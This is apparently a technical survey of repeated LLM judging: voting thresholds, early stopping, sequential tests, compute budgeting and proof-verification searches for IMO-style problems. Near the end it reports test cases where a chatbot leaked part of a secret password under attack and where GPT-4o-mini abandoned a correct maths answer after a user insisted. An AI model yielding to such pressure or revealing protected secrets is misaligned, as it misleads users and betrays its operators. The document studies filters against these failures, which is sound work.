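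Under unanimous acceptance, the system makes another call only if every vote so far has accepted the item. The first call always happens, the second happens with probability q, the third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of calls is therefore

1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−1) = (1 − q^k)/(1 − q)

A general t-of-k vote ends at the t-th acceptance or the v-th rejection, where v = k − t + 1. The chance that it ends at exactly the n-th call is

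C(n − 1, t − 1) × q^t × (1 − q)^(n−t) + C(n − 1, v − 1) × (1 − q)^v × q^(n−v)

For a majority of five, t and v are both 3. For an item with q = 0.9, voting stops after three calls 73% of the time, after four 22% and after five 5%, for an average of 3.32 calls.

The table applies these formulas to the verifier with T = 0.9 and F = 0.4, assuming every correct item has q = 0.9 and every wrong item has q = 0.4. The last two columns give the total calls for 1,000 items, which would be 5,000 without early stopping.

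| Rule | Calls per correct item | Calls per wrong item | Total if 5% are correct | Total if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 3.32 | 4.07 | 4,028 | 3,393 |
| 4 of 5 | 4.25 | 3.15 | 3,201 | 4,143 |
| 5 of 5 (unanimous acceptance) | 4.10 | 1.65 | 1,772 | 3,851 |

Unanimity needs fewer than half as many calls as majority rule if 5% of the items are correct. The two need the same number when about 76% are correct, and unanimity needs more when 90% are. These totals don't measure accuracy.

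Differences in q between items narrow the gap in average calls between unanimity and majority rule. In Iyengar's first example, the wrong items have a q of either 0.05 or 0.75, with an average of 0.47. Unanimity needs 2.25 calls on average for these items, compared with 1.84 if they all had a q of 0.47. Majority rule needs 3.53 calls instead of 4.12, because it takes the most calls when q is near one half, and none of these items has a q in that range.

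Early stopping would also have narrowed the gap between voting and progressive verification in Huang and colleagues' comparison. They ran all twelve votes on every proof, although GPT-5-mini accepted only about 32.5% of wrong proofs in a single vote. If voting stops at the first rejection, a wrong proof needs another call only when every earlier vote has accepted it, which happens at most 32.5% of the time. Wrong proofs would therefore take at most 1 + 11 × 0.325 = 4.6 calls on average. If a quarter of the proofs are correct, the average over all proofs is at most 6.2 calls. Progressive verification, which uses 2.4 times as much compute as one vote, would still use less than voting in most cases, but the difference would be at most 2.6-fold instead of fivefold.

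Stopping early can never save more than half of the calls under majority rule, because one side needs about half of the full number of votes to win. Li and Li prove that, as the number of votes grows, the share saved approaches m/(1 + m), where m is the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers. For accept-or-reject votes, m is |2q − 1|, so the saving approaches 44% at q = 0.9 but only 17% at q = 0.6. On stored answers to multiple-choice and school maths questions, stopping early saved 28% and 30% of 16 calls, respectively, without changing any result. With Llama-3-70B, savings reached 47% on easy maths problems but levelled off at 26% on harder ones, where its answers were more divided. Unanimous acceptance can save more than half of the calls, because it can reject an item after the first one.

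Running votes in batches is a compromise between finishing quickly and making few calls. Suppose an item needs twelve unanimous votes to be accepted, and each vote accepts it with probability q. When q = 0.4, three batches of four use about 4.1 calls on average, compared with 1.7 when votes run one at a time. When q = 0.9, batches use about 8.3 calls instead of 7.2, but finish in about 2.1 rounds instead of 7.2. Batches therefore save a lot of time for few extra calls when the verifier accepts most items.

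### Wald's sequential test

A fixed number of votes is too many for some items and too few for others. Yagubyan found that 11 replies were necessary on average, but only three for comparisons where the judge rarely changed its verdict. A sequential test instead continues collecting votes until the evidence is strong enough.

Abraham Wald developed such tests for quality control. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies them to evaluations of language models. It distinguishes rules for stopping once there is enough evidence to choose between two hypotheses from rules for stopping once an estimate is precise enough. Wald's test is of the first kind, which suits a verdict on one item, while the second kind suits measuring T and F.

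For a verifier, Wald's test keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each acceptance adds ln(T/F), and each rejection subtracts ln((1 − F)/(1 − T)), so the score is the log of the likelihood ratio that underlies the best fixed threshold. With target rates α for false acceptances and β for false rejections, the test accepts the item if the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and rejects it if the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). While the score is between these limits, the verifier votes again.

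With T = 0.9, F = 0.4 and both targets at 5%, an acceptance adds 0.81, a rejection subtracts 1.79, and the limits are 2.94 and −2.94. The test accepts an item if the first four votes are acceptances and rejects it if the first two are rejections. If votes are independent, the test uses on average about 5.6 votes on a correct item and 4.8 on a wrong one, with 2.2% false rejections and 3.8% false acceptances. The smallest fixed vote that meets both targets requires 6 acceptances out of 8. Even if voting stops once the result is settled, it uses on average 6.6 votes on a correct item and 4.9 on a wrong one, and it makes more errors of both kinds.

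However, the test sometimes needs many votes. In this example, about one item in nine needs more than eight. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), which uses Wald's test to decide when a debate between models has reached agreement, caps debates at six or eight rounds and labels the result of any debate that reaches the cap as a best effort.

Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. The score tends to rise for any item with q above about 0.69, whether or not the item is correct, so the test would accept a wrong item with q = 0.75 more often than not. It also uses the most calls on items with q near 0.69, where further votes give little information about correctness. Wald's error limits are reliable only if all correct items have roughly the same q and all wrong items do too.

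### Rules that certify the most common answer

Most recent stopping rules for language models test whether the leading answer so far is the one the model would give most often over many votes. For a verifier, this means testing whether q is above or below one half. These rules do not use T or F and need no labelled items.

*ConSol* (2025) uses Wald's test to check whether the most frequent answer gets more than half of the votes for the top two. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) uses the votes to compare how likely each leading candidate is to be the model's most common answer, and stops when one is sufficiently more likely than the others.

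Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, propose a rule that stays valid however often the system checks whether it can stop. The system keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each vote. In one simple version for two possible verdicts, a vote for the current leader multiplies the score by 1.6, and a vote against it multiplies the score by 0.4. If the leader is not the more likely verdict, the score has no tendency to grow, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. After a first vote establishes the leader, seven more votes for it in a row raise the score to 26.8, which is above 20, so the system can stop.

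Items with q near one half need a great many votes to certify. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also give a bound for when the number of votes is fixed in advance. By this bound, 10 votes at q = 0.9 and 600 at q = 0.55 are enough for 95% confidence that the majority matches the more likely verdict, though fewer sometimes suffice.

Collecting hundreds of votes on one item rarely makes sense, so *BARS* (2026) works within a fixed budget and can end without naming a majority. It also compares several earlier rules, including one that stops when the last few answers agree and one that stops when the leading answer's estimated probability reaches 90% or 95%. Such rules can save more calls than waiting until the result is certain, but they sometimes change the result. In Li and Li's tests, statistical rules changed between 1 and 22 of 1,200 outputs.

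None of these guarantees ensures that the verdict is correct. On coding rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B repeated some wrong verdicts every time, and a stopping rule would certify those after only a few votes. It would need far more votes on borderline items, which the judge sometimes gets right.

### Checking only the close votes

Another way to save calls is to take a few votes that need little compute and run a stronger check only if they disagree. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) uses three judges from different developers and sends cases where they disagree to a fourth model, GPT-6 Astra.

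Shu applied a similar rule to the seven-model code panel described earlier, using a fifth of the available tests to decide the verdict only when the models split 4–3. Accuracy rose from 82.4% to 85.6%. The panel had been wrong on 38% of the 4–3 splits, compared with 14% of the other items. But clear majorities were much more common, so they accounted for 370 of the panel's 569 errors, and the rule could not correct those 370. Using the tests alone on every item gave 87.6% accuracy with no calls to the seven judges. Checking only close votes saves money if the extra check is expensive, but running a few tests is cheap.

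*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when this approach fails. In the model, nine voters each err 20% of the time. In 10% of cases they share misleading evidence, and then each errs 80% or 90% of the time. A checker that errs 2% of the time replaces the verdict in about a quarter of cases. The table shows the share of final verdicts that are wrong.

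| Cases that receive a check | Shared evidence misleads 80% of voters | Shared evidence misleads 90% of voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| 5–4 and 6–3 votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| The same number at random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Largest expected gain first | 7.93% | 6.73% |

When the evidence misleads 90% of voters, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, because many errors are unanimous. All nine voters are wrong in 3.9% of cases and right in 12.1%, so about a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong. It is therefore best to check unanimous votes first. The checker must also avoid the voters' mistake. If the shared evidence always misleads the checker too, checking every case gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than checking none in the 80% scenario.

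Real agents can also agree on many errors. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at each of a set of professional tasks in areas such as banking and law. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. Disagreement was still a useful warning, since the most common value was wrong in 53% of disputed cases. At least one attempt gave a correct value in 74% of those cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore use one procedure to settle disputes and another to look for evidence against unanimous values. Both use the source files, so they can find errors that another vote would repeat.

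Sending only uncertain cases to a second judge works better if the second judge would have repeated the first one's confident mistakes anyway. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests a cheap judge alone and in combination with language models. The combination was more accurate than the best language model on its own. When the cheap judge was confidently wrong, the language models repeated its error in 80–88% of verdicts, depending on the settings, so having them recheck its confident verdicts would have corrected few of those mistakes.

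### More votes or longer reasoning

A developer can also spend extra tokens on a single, longer reading of the item. Huang and colleagues compared this with repeated checking by raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort and plotting balanced F1 against equivalent tokens. For the same number of tokens, repeated checks of the whole proof and progressive verification, in which any one failed check rejected the proof, both scored higher than longer reasoning. The checks could also run in parallel, whereas a model has to produce a long chain of reasoning in order.

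This is compatible with Pandit and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning helped more than majority voting, because an error found in any one reading decides the outcome under a veto but is usually outvoted under a majority rule.

The evidence favouring vetoes over longer reasoning comes from only one model, because Huang and colleagues could not adjust the reasoning effort of the Qwen models. Balanced F1 does not show which kind of error each option reduces. A veto can only lower the share of correct proofs accepted, but a more careful reading could raise it. Longer reasoning may therefore be the better choice for a developer with a strict cap on false rejections, even if it scores lower on balanced F1. Developers could also vote on proposed errors, as Nie and colleagues do. This did much better than voting on whole solutions at equal token use.

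### Generating candidates or checking them

In a system that writes several solutions and submits one, every extra vote uses compute that could have produced another solution. Singhi and colleagues compared two ways of using a fixed compute budget. Self-consistency used the whole budget to generate solutions. The other method generated fewer solutions, had a verifier judge each one several times, and picked the solution with the highest average score.

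For S solutions with V checks each, they measured cost as

C = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2, so a solution with 32 checks cost 65 times as much as one without any. With Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths problems, checking matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But at equal compute, self-consistency was better on small budgets. Checking needed eight times the compute to match it, and 128 times to beat its best result by 3.8%.

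With the stronger reasoning model QwQ-32B, checking needed only four times the compute to match self-consistency. Checking helped most on hard problems, nearly doubling the success rate on those from AIME 2024, a difficult school competition, but with 256 times the compute. These experiments used models that are now old, and a better verifier reduces the compute that checking needs. Fine-tuning alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of up to 16. Self-consistency also can't be used for proofs, so its lower compute use is not a reason to avoid checking them.

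Singhi and colleagues then found the best split between solutions and checks at each compute budget C. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew in proportion to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

A formula from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows why the best number of votes depends on the budget. Suppose a system generates N candidates and submits one at random from those that pass the vote. If a share p of candidates is correct and the whole vote has acceptance rates T and F, the chance of submitting a correct one is

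[pT/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N], with s = pT + (1 − p)F

The first factor is the vote's precision and the second is the chance that at least one candidate passes. More votes per candidate can raise precision, but they leave compute for fewer candidates. The table applies the formula to the verifier with single-vote rates of 0.9 and 0.4, with p = 0.3, independent votes and majority rule. Each vote takes as much compute as writing a candidate.

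| Votes per candidate | Candidates, budget 16 | Success, budget 16 | Candidates, budget 64 | Success, budget 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 49% | 32 | 49% |
| 3 | 4 | 52% | 16 | 54% |
| 5 | 2 | 44% | 10 | 57% |
| 9 | 1 | 30% | 6 | 61% |

Nine votes per candidate give the worst result with a budget of 16, which is enough for only one candidate, and the best result with a budget of 64. Real votes share mistakes, so they raise precision less than independent votes would, which shifts the best choice towards more candidates with fewer votes each.

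Iyengar's budget planner, SPLIT, uses the formula to choose how many candidates and votes to use. It estimates the acceptance rates and the correlation between votes from a labelled pilot on half the questions, with 32 answers to each, then makes a plan for the other half. Iyengar tested it on the eight judges' verdicts described earlier, with budgets from 16 to 1,024. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, each plan fell short of the best plan in hindsight.

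| Plan | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always nine votes | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Always one vote | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Rule based on Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| SPLIT, assuming independent votes | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| SPLIT, using the pilot questions' own rates | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Always using nine votes was never the best plan. One vote was almost ideal on MATH-500, where repeated votes added nothing, but it lost 2.6 points on GPQA, where they helped. The rule based on the exponents did well on MATH-500, although Iyengar had adapted it from a setting with a different verifier and method of choosing the answer. All these results depend on the assumption that a judge's vote takes as much compute as a new answer. If votes took much less compute, more of them would be worthwhile.

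The planner's main cost is the labelled pilot. For measuring an average acceptance rate, a vote on a new item is more informative than another vote on the same item, because it also averages out differences between items. Repeats are worthwhile only if items are expensive to label. If labelling an item costs as much as L votes, the most efficient number of votes per item is

√(L × average of q(1 − q) / Var(q))

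For the wrong items in Iyengar's example, this is about four if a label costs as much as 16 votes. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* tests a simpler decision, using measurement calls to choose between one call and a vote. The chosen option did better than the other on 120 new items.

Once a plan is fixed, the system can also stop generating at the first accepted candidate. This does not change the chance of success, because the first candidate to pass is as likely to be correct as one picked at random from all that pass. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping there used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success rate. Using the saved budget on problems that still had no accepted candidate raised success by 0.56 points on average.

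The threshold for accepting an answer should also be more lenient when the budget is small. On a benchmark of real software bugs, a model estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With only one patch per bug, rejecting those below 50% lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had no other patch to submit. The planner therefore accepted every patch when there was only one, used a lenient threshold with two, and became stricter with four or more.

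## Systems that generate solutions until a vote accepts one

Many systems write a solution, put it to a vote and try again if the vote rejects it. If the vote rejects a correct solution, the system can use some extra compute to produce another, but if the vote accepts a wrong one, the search ends and the user receives it. Most systems that search this way therefore reject a solution if even one judgement goes against it. Nie and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which losing a rare correct proof was the worse error.

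### The chance of ending with a correct solution

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The whole vote accepts a correct attempt with probability T and an incorrect one with probability F. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability a = pT, and its total probability of acceptance is s = pT + (1 − p)F.

The system submits the first solution that passes and gives up after N attempts. It succeeds on attempt n if the vote rejects the first n − 1 attempts and the next one is correct and passes, which has probability (1 − s)^(n−1) × a. Adding these probabilities for every n up to N gives a geometric series, whose sum is the success formula used earlier to split a compute budget:

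chance of success = a × [1 + (1 − s) + … + (1 − s)^(N−1)] = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so no number of attempts can raise success above a/s, the precision of the vote. With no limit on N, the system makes 1/s attempts on average.

The table shows the formula's results for the earlier verifier, which accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones on a single vote. These results assume that one attempt in ten is correct and that the votes are independent.

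| Rule | Precision | Average attempts until one passes | Success within 5 attempts | Within 20 | Within 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 20% | 2.2 | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 26% | 2.6 | 23% | 26% | 26% |
| 4 of 5 | 54% | 5.9 | 33% | 53% | 54% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimous acceptance) | 87% | 14.6 | 26% | 65% | 84% |

Under majority rule, the system soon submits a solution, but only about a quarter of its submissions are correct. Under unanimity, 87% are correct, but the system needs almost six times as many attempts. It needs only about 2.7 times as many votes (28 against 10) if voting on each attempt stops once the result is settled, because most attempts are wrong and soon get a rejection, which ends the voting. With a limit of fewer than 12 attempts, requiring 4 of 5 votes is better than requiring unanimity, which too often leaves the system with nothing to submit.

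Shared mistakes can greatly lower the maximum accuracy of these systems. If votes on the same solution have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, precision falls from 87% to 34% under unanimity and from 26% to 21% under majority rule.

False acceptances matter little in a short search. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* proves that they lower the chance of success by at most N × F, compared with a verifier that has the same T and never accepts a wrong solution. For the unanimous vote in the table, the actual loss is half a percentage point with 5 attempts and 11 points with 50.

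### Why long searches collect false acceptances

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argued that false acceptances limit how much retrying can improve accuracy. They studied short programming tasks, accepting programs that passed the tests from two standard benchmarks and then checking them for correctness with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the first tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models would not match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because the share of their accepted programs that were correct was lower than that accuracy.

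Stroebl and colleagues also gave each outcome a value: 1 for a correct submission, 0 for no submission, and a penalty for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though making more attempts did not itself reduce the value. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

The formula alone does not explain a limit of five. If a wrong submission has penalty c, the expected value for one problem is

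[(a − c(1 − p)F)/s] × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The sign of this expression does not depend on N, so the best number of attempts is either zero or as many as possible. Trying is worthwhile if c is below 6.4 for the unanimous vote in the table, or below 0.35 for the majority vote.

An intermediate limit on the number of attempts makes sense when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the model has p = 0.5 on half of the problems and cannot solve the rest (p = 0). With the same unanimous vote, the system submits a solution to 97% of the solvable problems within ten attempts, and 98% of those submissions are correct. On an unsolvable problem, each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, so the system submits a wrong solution about 10% of the time within ten attempts and 64% within a hundred. After the first few attempts, most of the problems still without a submission are unsolvable. Stroebl and colleagues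 found this pattern in their data because many tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The effect was much weaker for some model families, such as Code Llama, so their best limits were often much higher.

Differences in difficulty between problems also make retrying less useful than the average success rate suggests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that Llama-3-8B solved 27% of maths problems per attempt on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

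The tests in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments give the same result every time, so rerunning them would not raise the accuracy ceiling. Voting over sampled model judgements can raise it, but only by removing wrong solutions that the model sometimes rejects.

### Accepting only after every check passes

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, use one model to write, check and revise proofs. The checker lists critical errors and gaps in the justification. In an optional step, the model reviews this list and deletes mistaken objections. It then revises the proof and checks it again. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five out of five checks, and rejects it if critical errors or major gaps persist across rounds. Huang and Yang describe the number of rounds only as "sufficient", and they run the procedure several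 times on a problem if necessary.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, let them choose the best of 32 solutions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the five-check rule, because the system also revises its proofs and can start again. Huang and Yang did not measure the checker's error rates. They say from experience that it seldom misses a critical error, that a few more checks would very likely catch one it had missed, and that it sometimes objects to steps a mathematician would consider obvious.

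Revision makes such objections less harmful. If the model disagrees with an objection, it is instructed to rewrite the passage so that the misunderstanding does not recur. This can raise the q of a correct but terse proof, which more votes on the original text could not do. However, a revision may also remove what the checker noticed without fixing the underlying error. The formula for fresh attempts assumes fixed p, T and F, so it describes these systems only roughly.

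*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter rule, under which a proof must pass all 64 checks. The search starts with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each. In every later round, the system takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each one with eight of its checks, preferring those that found problems. The model writes a revised proof for each pair, or 512 new proofs per round. The search ends when a proof passes or after 16 rounds.

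A proof needs a probability q of about 0.989 of passing each check to have an even chance of passing 64 independent checks. With q = 0.95, it would pass all 64 only 4% of the time. Requiring every check to pass is practical because the system can keep revising a proof until the checks almost never reject it.

Human experts then graded the best proof for each problem. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that the model typically identified the real faults in its proofs for the other problems. They did not run the search with a lower threshold, so the results do not show whether 64 checks were necessary.

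### Votes that label training data

Shao and colleagues also use votes to label new proofs for training the verifier, with a different rule:

1. The verifier writes several separate analyses of a proof and gives the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 in each.
2. If an analysis reports a problem, the model reviews that analysis several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the reviews confirm the problem.
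3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof receives that score as its label. If none of the analyses contains a real problem, the label is 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to human experts.

An objection counts against the proof only if a majority decides it is real, as in Nie and colleagues' later method. Unlike a t-of-k rule, the procedure can leave a proof undecided, which is reasonable for training data because a missing proof does less harm than a wrong label. The procedure replaced all human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and quality checks found good agreement with experts.

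Shao and colleagues used a plain majority of eight analyses to measure how often the model proves a theorem in one attempt. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, similarly accepts a final proof if at least two of three GPT-5.5 votes are in favour. Those votes only score the result, and the search uses a separate verifier. A false rejection in scoring lowers the measured result instead of leading to another attempt, so a strict threshold is less justified.

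### A 2026 system and its threshold

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron system, which competed officially in the 2026 IMO. The system uses three versions of one model: a general one and two trained further on proofs, one by imitating worked examples and the other by reinforcement learning. In the first round, the three versions write a total of 384 proofs of a problem. Each of the two specially trained versions then judges every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements are readable and give it full marks. If no proof passes, the system revises up to 16 of the best ones to produce 192 new proofs. It continues until a proof passes or it has completed eight rounds in all.

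The system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than a gold medal required. It accepted proofs of four problems, and all four received full marks. The search on problems 3 and 6 continued until time ran out, which means no proof passed all 16 judgements. The system submitted its highest-ranked proof for each of these problems, and each proof received one point. The strict rule led to no serious false acceptances, though four accepted proofs are a small sample.

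Moshkov and colleagues then tested other thresholds on 300 proofs from a separate run on 30 problems. They used three models from other developers to determine which proofs were correct. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Judgements needed | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Wrong proofs accepted (of 177) | Share of accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
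| 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 62.5% |
| 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 | 65% |

Unanimity rejected 81% of the correct proofs in this sample, which is far too many for judging single submissions. But the system still accepted a proof for 25 of the 30 problems because it had hundreds of attempts at each. The system can also revise a rejected proof, or submit it at the end if no proof passes.

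Lowering the threshold to 14 admitted slightly more wrong proofs (28) than correct ones (27). Lowering it again to 12 admitted another 35 correct proofs and 15 wrong ones, so there was little reason to stop at 14. The reversal may be due to chance, because the proofs come from only 30 problems and the confidence intervals are wide. The sample also contains an unusually large share of difficult proofs with high scores, so the percentages do not apply to all the proofs in a search. Moshkov and colleagues did not repeat the search with a lower threshold.

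Using two versions of the model as judges also helped. The version trained by imitation unanimously accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other version rejected six of them. Using both versions also meant rejecting 15 more correct proofs, which in a search mostly means more attempts. Adding eight judgements from the general version removed two more proofs, both correct.

Of the two wrong proofs that passed, one had only a minor logical fault and scored 6 out of 7. The other used an invalid symmetry argument to reach a result that a counterexample disproves. All three versions judged each proof eight times and gave it full marks every time, so no threshold on the 24 judgements of each proof could have rejected either one without rejecting every proof.

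These searches use a lot of compute. The system had generated 707 million tokens by the time it found the last proof it submitted, and 2.31 billion by the end of the competition run. Problem 1 took under 6 million tokens to solve.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research in mathematics and theoretical computer science, gives even more weight to objections. Several reviewers check the finished proof, and the system merges objections that make the same point. One concrete fatal error is enough to reject the proof, no matter how many reviewers approved it. The system then revises the proof, or looks for a new approach if the error undermines the main idea.

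### Repeated and progressive checks on six problems

Most of these reports describe a single rule, but Huang and colleagues at Tsinghua compared two in the same system, using Gemini 3 Pro on the six problems of the 2025 IMO. One version required a proof to pass twelve checks of the whole text, and the other used progressive verification with up to four rounds, totalling at most 15 checks. In both, the model revised a rejected proof and resubmitted it. The researchers graded the final proofs themselves using the competition's marking scheme.

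| | No checking | Twelve repeated checks | Progressive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Problem 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Problem 3 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Problem 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Problem 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Problem 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (out of 42) | 13 | 17 | 22 |
| Equivalent output tokens | 129,000 | 1,310,000 | 985,000 |

Progressive checks scored five points more than repeated checks and used 25% fewer tokens. This is weak evidence that progressive checks lead to better proofs, because there were only six problems and one result for each method. Four of the five points come from problem 1, and the advantage of repeated checks over no checking comes entirely from problem 3. No run used majority voting, so the experiment did not test whether a veto works better than a majority inside a search.

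The group repeated the comparison three times on MathArena Apex, a set of 12 difficult problems with known final answers. Accuracy rose over successive revisions with both methods, and progressive checks again used tokens more efficiently. But the model also turned some correct solutions into wrong ones while revising them. A false rejection can therefore cause a system to lose a correct solution if it keeps only the latest version. The Nemotron system reduces this risk by keeping earlier proofs in its pool.

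Huang and Yang got a better result on the same competition with an older Gemini model. They ran their procedure repeatedly on each problem and used different prompts, so the two results do not show which checking rule is better.

### Choosing a rule for a target failure rate

The same approach works for text that has to meet some standard of safety or quality. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, have a model generate a response and n checkers vote on it. If fewer than k approve, the model writes a new response, and this continues until one passes. There is no limit on attempts, so the failure rate is one minus the precision:

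failure rate = (1 − p)F/s

If a check costs c times as much as a response, the average cost of an accepted response, measured in unchecked responses, is

cost = (1 + nc)/s

Both formulas use the acceptance rates of the whole vote. To choose n and k, a developer first collects some responses, labels them as good or bad and has the checkers vote on each one many times. A program then calculates the failure rate and compute use for every combination of n and k, and the developer picks the one that meets the target with the least compute.

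Watts and Sokol estimate the rates in two ways. The simpler method uses the average approval rates for good and bad responses, as in the binomial model, so it is too optimistic when the approval rate q differs between bad responses. The second method, which needs more data, calculates each sampled response's chance of passing from its own approval rate and averages the results.

They tried the method on two tasks:

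- **A maths problem:** GPT-4o-mini usually solved it at first, but gave a wrong answer in 62 of 100 trials after the user insisted on one. Checkers approved 73% of the good responses and 21% of the bad ones, and a check cost 0.29 times as much as a response.
- **A secret password:** A customer-service chatbot based on GPT-3.5 revealed part of a password in 11 of 50 responses to one attack. Checkers approved 95% of the good responses and 18% of the bad ones, and a check cost 1.41 times as much as a response.

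For the maths problem, the simpler estimate implies that requiring 4 approvals out of 6 keeps failures below 5% with the least compute. It predicts that this rule would have a failure rate of 3.7% and use 8.8 times as much compute as an unchecked response.

Watts and Sokol then ran the whole procedure with six checkers until it had accepted 1,000 responses in each task.

| | Maths problem | Password |
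|---|---|---|
| Failures without checking | 62% | 22% |
| Failures predicted from average rates | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Failures predicted from each response's own rate | 17.2% | 4.2% |
| Failures measured | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Responses generated for 1,000 accepted | 2,405 | 1,137 |

The paper gives the rule as 4 approvals out of 6, but its formulas produce the published predictions only with 3 out of 6. With 4 out of 6, the predictions from average rates would be 3.7% and 0.4%. The number of responses generated for the maths problem also fits 3 out of 6 much better, so the experiments probably used that rule. If so, they support the estimates but used a weaker filter than the paper describes.

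Both estimates imply that the failure rate falls exponentially as the developer spends more. Using the second, Watts and Sokol calculate that a tenfold reduction in the failure rate adds about 10 times the cost of an unchecked response for the maths problem and 13 times for the password. They extrapolate that reaching one failure in a trillion would take 109 and 160 times that cost, respectively. They prove that the exponential fall continues indefinitely if the response with the highest approval rate is good, because the threshold can then be set above the approval rate of every bad response. The system may have to reject many good responses too.

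A developer cannot confirm that condition by sampling. Suppose one in a thousand responses to the maths problem is wrong but always approved. A sample of 100 responses would include no such response 90% of the time. Yet these responses would keep the failure rate above 0.2% under every threshold, because at most 38% of responses are good. Two wrong proofs passed all 24 Nemotron judgements, so such cases do occur. The trillion-to-one figures therefore describe the fitted model, and the experiments tested failure rates only down to about 3%.
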